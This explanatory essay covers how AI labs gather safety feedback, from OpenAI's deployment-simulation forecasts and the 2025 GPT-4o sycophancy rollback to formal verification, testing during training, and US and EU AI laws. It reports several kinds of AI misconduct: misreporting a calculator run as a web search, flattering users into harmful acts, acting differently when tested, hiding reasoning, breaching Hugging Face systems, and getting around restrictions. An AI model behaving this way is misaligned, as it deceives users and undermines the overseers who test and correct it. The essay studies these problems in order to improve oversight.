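OpenAI can now use computation to get some of the evidence that used to require exposing a model to the public. Its method, Deployment Simulation, estimates before release how often a new model will misbehave once the public uses it. OpenAI takes real conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and deletes the earlier model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and an AI grader checks it for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

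OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools, and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

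Some forecasts were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model does a sum with its web browser but presents it as a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

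For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes a safety team most needs to know about. But the team can't tell in advance which categories those will be. The researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the results, but they had improved the method after GPT-5.4 was public, so the test didn't quite match real forecasting conditions.

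The method also depends on people having already used an earlier model, because OpenAI replays their conversations with it. It works best if people use the new model in much the same way. Old conversations would probably have revealed little about the long-running model that OpenAI paused, because earlier models gave up when they hit restrictions that this one tried to get around.

Agents are harder to test this way because they act as well as talk, and an unreleased model repeating old tasks with real tools could delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access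 to network services, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

The digital bank Nubank runs a similar check on its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes, and such runs have revealed agents failing to use their tools properly. But the bank substitutes imitations for any tools that change records, so it quickly learns what an agent will try to do, but not how the bank's systems will respond.

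### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Unlike tests, a mathematical proof can cover every possible case. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner, the start-up Theorem, took a few weeks.

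The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Anthropic restated the tests as mathematical claims about the compiled programs, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and show that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

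A proof-checking program called Rocq verified the proofs, so people did not have to read them. They could not have read them all anyway, because the proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

A proof can also replace billions of trial runs. If one random input in ten billion crashes a program, a tester needs about thirty billion tries for a 95% chance of seeing the crash. A correct proof must account for that input, however rare it is. OpenNET reports that while writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

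The proofs leave out programs that run several tasks at once, code that programs load while running, and hardware that behaves incorrectly. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that anyone relying on such a proof also has to trust its definitions, the mathematical models of the chip and the operating system, and the proof checker. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties have been proved.

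The biggest omission from a proof is anything nobody thought to state. A hospital program could be correctly proven never to crash and still give patients the wrong dose because it converts pounds to kilograms wrongly. Claude could probably use a proof to check the conversion too, but only if someone asked. For some parts of a program, nobody can write the requirement down exactly. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and the screens people use to its seat, for which there is no formula.

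Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying what a program should do and modelling it correctly. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the Anthropic project supports their claim. In another part of that project, Claude wrote a program that runs a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The team still ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's version and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known oddities. Only such a comparison could show that the formal account described Python as people use it.

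Computing power may also help to find logic bugs, which are errors where a program breaks an unwritten rule. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. But someone may still have to decide whether a program has broken an unwritten rule.

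### Harms that need many uses

If a harm strikes a fraction *p* of uses, independently each time, the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

It takes about 300,000 uses to be reasonably sure of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. A product with 100,000 uses a day reaches that number in three days. Twenty preview partners who each used the product 500 times a day would need a month, more than twice as long as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted.

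The same arithmetic applies to simulated uses. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing a misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A run of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI could replay more conversations, but a replay stops at the model's reply and can't show what a person would have done after reading it.

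Someone also has to notice the harm and report it. If only one in ten cases is reported, it takes about three million uses to have a 95% chance of at least one report, and by then the product will have harmed about 30 people. Many harms also happen without the product, so one report is weak evidence that the product is to blame. Researchers would need about 2.3 million uses of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new version had doubled the rate of a harm from one to two in 100,000.

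Popular products reach these numbers quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm affecting one user in 100,000 each week would have shown up almost at once, but it would have affected about 5,000 people in the first week.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in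 check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no automated test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions when its measurements were favourable, and it chose to release it.

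The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users found ChatGPT praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

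OpenAI therefore noticed the fault two days after the update reached everyone and removed it about two days later. Few companies could withdraw a faulty product from hundreds of millions of people so quickly. But the rollback did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine on the model's encouragement, and nobody knows how many people did such things.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the release. The fault was not rare, and the small test had already exposed people to it. The test measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like flattery, so the fault made the results look better. Wentworth described the same problem with human raters. After the full release, people could describe in their own words what ChatGPT had said to them, which was more informative than a thumbs up.

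OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It can now test in advance for a fault it had to learn about from the public in 2025. Checking for known faults therefore takes less time and effort over time, but finding the next unfamiliar fault may still take just as much exposure to users.

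### Harms that take months

In its first explanation of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can give a reply a thumbs up within seconds, but it may take months to find out whether that user has become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied this by having 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes the experiment. Participants used text or one of two kinds of voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects, or whatever they chose. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness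 and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The researchers set only a daily minimum for chatbot use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use instead of resulting from it. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. Four weeks is long for an experiment of this kind, but it is too short to show whether the dependence would have faded or deepened after six months.

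Suppose dependence takes six months to appear and the company releases a new version every three weeks. By the time the first results arrive, it will have released about eight more versions. Someone who has used the product throughout will have used nine versions, and researchers will struggle to tell which one caused the harm. Recruiting more people would make the result more precise but would not produce it any sooner.

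The company could keep some volunteers on the first version for the whole six months. That would show how the first version affects people, but the company would have replaced it eight times by then. The result would still be useful if the harm came from something all nine versions shared, such as remembering personal details. If the harm came from something that changed with each version, such as the model's tone, the company would have to start the test again.

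Companies can try to save time by looking for early signs of a slow harm. In April 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but did not yet check for it before release. By June 2026, it was one of the categories that Sheahan and Carroll tracked, so an AI grader could look for it in thousands of replies before a launch. This is an improvement, but the grader judges a single reply, and a reply that seems warm and harmless might still contribute to dependence when someone uses the model every evening for months. Only long studies can show whether the early signs predict the eventual harm, and until then the company risks relying on another measure like the thumbs up.

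### Testers with days instead of weeks

Even where computing power can speed up feedback, people have to design the tests and interpret the results. Some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send.

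Suppose a tester can send 2,000 requests a day. Over five days, those 10,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at least once in about 3,300 requests. In three weeks, the tester could detect behaviours about four times as rare. Skilled testers do better because they look for weaknesses instead of sending requests at random, but they need time to work out what to try.

Testing has become more expensive too. One company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to find serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. AI companies also choose whether to let outsiders test their models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he thought this led to the short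 deadlines and limited access.

Outside testers also lack the private conversations that OpenAI replays. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Outsiders are therefore least able to predict how agents will behave, even though agents can do more harm than a chatbot that only talks.

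Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A lab that speeds up its tests without securing them will increase the risk of such harm.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

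This shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, not that it usually thinks about them. But in between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, it mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running a thousand times as many tests will measure its behaviour in tests more precisely and make the lab more confident in a wrong conclusion.

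Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. But they consist mostly of ordinary requests and rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Testers usually have to invent situations that do, and models recognise invented situations as tests much more easily. The graders also rely partly on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

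## How rules and institutions could keep feedback in place

A lab that spends six months looking for slow harms, while its rivals launch new models every few weeks, will probably lose customers to them. If a law makes every lab wait, none of them falls behind by waiting. A law can also protect outsiders, whose losses don't appear in any lab's accounts. Governments have made drug companies wait like this since the 1960s, so there is a long record of the benefits and drawbacks.

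### How a drug reaches the public

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then in phases on larger and larger groups of people. The results of each phase have to justify moving on to the next. The group sizes and phase lengths below come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell the drug. The last column shows the rarest side effect that each phase would have a 95% chance of revealing if 100, 300 or 3,000 people took the drug.

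| Phase | People | Usual length | Main question | Rarest side effect it would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose is safe? | 1 in 34 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Does it seem to work? | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 1 in 1,000 |

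The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of clinical trials and a third of those pass the second. About 77 of every 100 drugs therefore fail before the third phase, when at most a few hundred people have taken any one of them.

Testing a new drug on a small group protects people only if doctors also wait between one person's dose and the next. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, the first people ever to receive it, at intervals of about ten minutes. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Every man had received his dose by the time the doctors understood what was happening. An expert group later advised giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting to see how that person reacts before giving it to anyone else.

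The phases are expensive. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), using confidential figures from drug companies, put the average cost of an approved drug at $2.6 billion, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), using public accounts, found a median of about $1 billion. Waiting years for a drug that turns out to work also harms patients.

Even so, trials miss many safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 71 of them were later withdrawn or received a serious new warning or a safety notice. The first such event typically came about four years after approval.

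Trials can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors took as a warning of sudden death. A later trial in heart attack patients counted deaths instead. Its independent safety board stopped the test of these two drugs early. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had improved what was being measured, much as flattery improved ChatGPT's ratings, but they made patients more likely to die.

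The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed compulsory tests for widely used AI models, modelled on how the FDA weighs costs and benefits. His article *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* says that the head of Google DeepMind now also supports testing before release. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* objects that nobody can yet reliably judge a finished AI system by examining it or watching it in tests. Unlike a drug, an AI system might behave better because it is being tested. A drug also stays the same for years, so evidence about it stays useful, whereas a lab may replace its model before a long trial ends.

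### Which rule restores which condition

Drug regulation combines several rules that lawmakers could also apply to AI individually. Each rule helps meet some of the four conditions for useful feedback but does little for the others.

| Rule | Failure is bearable | Error is visible in time | Cause is traceable | Step is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access with criteria for stopping | Yes, because fewer people are exposed | Only if stages last long enough | Helps, if others still use the old version | Helps, because few people depend on the new version |
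| Minimum testing period | No | Yes, for faults that appear within the period | No | Leaves time to cancel the release |
| Duty to be able to roll back | Shortens the harm | No | No | Yes, for the product but not its effects |
| Incident reporting | Protects people who come later | Yes, once someone notices | Only if someone investigates | No |
| Independent audits | No | Reveal missing checks more often than faults | Help, if they require good records | Can confirm that rollback works |
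| Testing during training and internal use | Only if the lab contains the model | Yes, earlier than other tests | Yes | Yes, if the lab has kept earlier versions |
| Liability for outside harm | Gives a reason to limit harm | Gives a reason to look | Victims must prove the cause | Gives a reason to prepare |

Staged access works best if the company writes down its criteria for stopping before the first stage begins. In large drug trials, an independent board sees the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial. A lab could give a similar board access to its incident data, so the people who promised customers a launch date would not be the only ones judging whether to keep it.

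A minimum testing period helps only if it lasts long enough for faults to appear. Lawmakers would also have to exempt urgent repairs, or the rule would keep a known fault in place while the company tested the fix.

A law requiring companies to be able to roll back a release would make them keep the old version ready and practice returning to it. A lab can't roll back a model after publishing its weights, so a strict requirement would effectively ban open weights. Lawmakers could keep most models open by limiting the requirement to those with dangerous abilities.

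Incident reports let other companies learn from a failure without repeating it. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney proposes an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it is free to criticise the regulator. Watney's version would also investigate near misses.

Liability would restore the selfish reason for caution that cheap building removes. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability is weakest against the worst errors. It also depends on courts deciding who is to blame for what an agent did. A proposal that appears alongside the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* is for prosecutors to try applying the American computer-crime law to labs whose agents break into other people's systems. That would raise hard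 questions about intent, so the proposal would also have Congress extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

### Tests that begin during training

Unlike a drug in storage, an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists dangers that testing just before release does little to address: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue its own aims while the lab is training or using it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect labs to use their most advanced systems internally first, so checks that begin at public launch would begin late.

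Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of that paper, bases his proposal for testing during training on the same point. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote after the Hugging Face breach, Axios reports.

Labs save copies of a model as they train it, so outsiders could test one every two weeks. If a twelve-week training run produced a model that deceives its users, and the deception first appeared in the week-eight test, engineers could narrow the cause to the previous two weeks of training and go back to the week-six copy. With only a test at the end, they would have to search all twelve weeks.

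The drawback is that testers would be handling a model whose behavior nobody knows yet, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests and tighter containment would help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders. Labs would also have to show some of their most valuable secrets to outsiders, who are already short of time. A practical version might use automated tests on every copy and call in people when the results change sharply.

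### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced models, and the European Union has its own rules. As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
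| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
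| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compulsory yearly audit by outsiders | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Fixed limit on the size or pace of steps | None | None | None | None |

The state laws mainly require developers to disclose information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The developer must also publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" releasing it, so the law doesn't require any time between the report and the release. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement.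 The statement is a form of registration that the company renews every two years or when its details change, and it involves no judgement about whether a model is safe.

SB 53 can make a lab's voluntary promise binding. If a lab's framework says it will stop a staged release when a certain warning sign appears, the lab breaks the law by continuing. However, the lab writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The lab also decides when an updated model differs enough from the old one to need a new report. It could therefore make many small updates without reporting on any of them, even if together they changed the model a great deal.

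The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, such as when training passes a certain amount of computing or more users gain access. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise must restrict it, withdraw it or not release it. The Code lists gradual access as one possible safeguard. Signatories also agree to estimate when they will have a model with a higher level of risk than any they have now. This makes them think about the size of the next step, but they can take it as soon as they judge the risk acceptable.

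The Code also sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for the most urgent cases and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

These deadlines apply only to events that the law counts as incidents, which may exclude some of the most informative ones. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers in California must report a stolen model or a loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed. They must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard for a developer to judge. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required a report. Late amendments narrowed some categories to events that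 cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois adopted much the same definition.

OpenAI reported the breach to the European regulator, but it was unclear whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its effects, such as death or damage to property, and that definition predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission interprets the definition as including serious cybersecurity breaches, though no court has confirmed this. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

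In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that American and European rules concentrate on systems offered to outside users, and that unclear scope could let internal systems escape oversight. Apollo Research argues that the EU's AI Act covers a system once a company starts using it internally, but not the research and testing before that. California requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

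The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to face the main duties, takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in under 18 hours. A company with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes, whereas the European maximum would equal about 11 days of its revenue. New York originally set its fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If delaying a launch by a day would cost a lab millions of dollars, protecting its reputation is a stronger reason to obey than avoiding the fine.

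Illinois has added the most substantial new check by requiring audits of AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on what they find. The developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of their report within 30 days. The auditors will check whether the developer complies with the law and has proper internal controls, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits. Members of Congress have circulated a draft that would license auditors nationally, and Virginia is studying a similar idea, according to DLA Piper (2026).

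### When approval makes steps larger

None of these laws requires official approval before a release, the way the FDA must approve a new drug before it is sold. Many people who want stricter rules would add that requirement. The main objection is that it would weaken the habit of small steps it is meant to protect.

Approval costs a company roughly the same whether it submits one change or fifty, so the company submits changes in batches. By the batch-size formula, quadrupling the fixed cost of a release doubles the most economical number of changes to include. Larger releases are harder to review, so more faults get through, and officials may respond by demanding more paperwork. Repairs have to wait in the same queue. A lab that must wait six months for permission will keep improving its model, so the public may get half a year's progress at once. During the wait, the lab's staff will be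 using a more capable model that fewer outsiders have seen.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed surveys of how companies deliver software. Teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change board, released less often, took longer to deliver each change and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. *Accelerate* concludes that this kind of approval was worse than having no approval process. It recommends that colleagues review each other's changes and that automated tests catch bad ones.

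The finding is plausible, because a board that meets once a week and reads a summary of each change is unlikely to find a fault that the programmers missed. But the surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own companies, and fragile software may both slow a company down and make it more likely to set up a board. The surveys also measured how often changes failed, and a board that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly affect that figure. They are also weak evidence about regulators who run their own tests rather than only reading summaries.

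Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by requiring approval only where the danger justifies it. In the same surveys, teams that needed approval only for high-risk changes delivered software neither better nor worse than others. The FDA does something similar for medical software. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future updates with its product. The plan sets out what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each change and what counts as a pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without applying again, so it has no reason to save them up.

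This approach depends on telling risky changes from safe ones, and the current laws use training computation as a rough guide. That guide is already becoming less reliable, both by covering too many models and by missing capable ones. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had intended the rules for five to 15 companies. The Institute for Law & AI expects the opposite problem in California, where more efficient training will probably produce models that fall below the 10²⁶ threshold but are more capable than today's best.

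Lawmakers could also limit how many people a new version reaches, instead of asking for documents. Suppose a company may give any new version to 1,000 people without permission, then increase that number tenfold each week unless a stated warning sign appears. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 each week would harm about 11 people by the end of the third week, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing it. If the company had released the version to 100 million people at once, the fault would have harmed about 10,000 in the first week.

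Unlike paperwork, a wait of this kind gives companies no reason to bundle changes into large releases, because it delays every change equally, however many a release contains. But the company must be able to release the next version to its first thousand people while the last one is still spreading. If it had to wait for each version to finish spreading, every version would contain at least five weeks of changes. The limit also wouldn't contain a fault that takes three months to appear, because the version would reach 100 million people in the sixth week. For an agent, lawmakers would have to limit which systems it can reach as well as how many people use it.

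### Rules that change as people learn

Lawmakers face Collingridge's dilemma too, because they have to write rules before they know which dangers matter most. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. They still want governments to regulate now, since waiting also shapes what happens. But they want governments to expect to be partly wrong, and to write laws that provide from the start for collecting evidence and revising the rules.

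Watney gives an example of how quickly expert opinion can change. Two or three years ago, he writes, people working on AI safety generally wanted labs to train models on alignment research, so that the models would learn what people wanted from them. Many now want labs to leave it out of training, because it can teach a model how to evade safeguards. A law that required labs to follow the earlier advice might now be doing harm.

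Governments have tried experimental rules, for instance by letting companies test products under supervision. *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech* (Winickoff and King) describes Dutch trials of self-driving vehicles on real roads, which the authorities used to adjust their policies and technical standards. But in *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022) found that governments in general had been slow to adopt experimental laws and had tended to do so after the critical period of innovation was over.

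AI law is moving at about that speed. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition of a reportable incident. If the legislature passes one in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, 18 months after the breach. At the pace of its last two launches, OpenAI would release about ten more models in that time. Illinois expects its first official report on how to update its AI law in January 2029.

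Governments can act much faster when a few officials have the power to decide. The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn the same day it sent the order, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But neither decision followed criteria that labs or the public could read beforehand, which makes the decisions hard to learn from or object to.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a compromise for California in which the legislature would define the main kinds of incident by events anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and a state agency could add others by regulation. The state could also warn other developers confidentially about a shared weakness. An agency that could add a category within two months would be only about one model behind. Lawmakers could make the agency's mistakes easier to undo by having these additions expire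 after a year or two unless the agency showed they had been useful.

Revision can also weaken a law before anyone has learned from it. California and New York cut their maximum fines before their laws took effect, and the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act before all of it applied. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser see no shame in revising a law, but they acknowledge that American pressure seems to have influenced the European proposal. If companies can get rules loosened without producing evidence, a law that is easy to change may mostly change in their favour.

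Watney doubts there will be time to learn at the usual pace. After Hiroshima, governments took 18 years to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and he expects far less time with AI. He also thinks major laws tend to pass in a rush after a shock, so he wants people to work out detailed proposals beforehand. That would save months of drafting, though it would not shorten the time it takes to see a rule's results.

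When lawmakers expect to learn slowly, it matters a great deal how strict their first rules are. The American rules on genetic research started strict, so if they were wrong at first, the result was delayed research. American AI laws instead let labs release models as fast as they like, and lawmakers tighten the rules after something has gone wrong.
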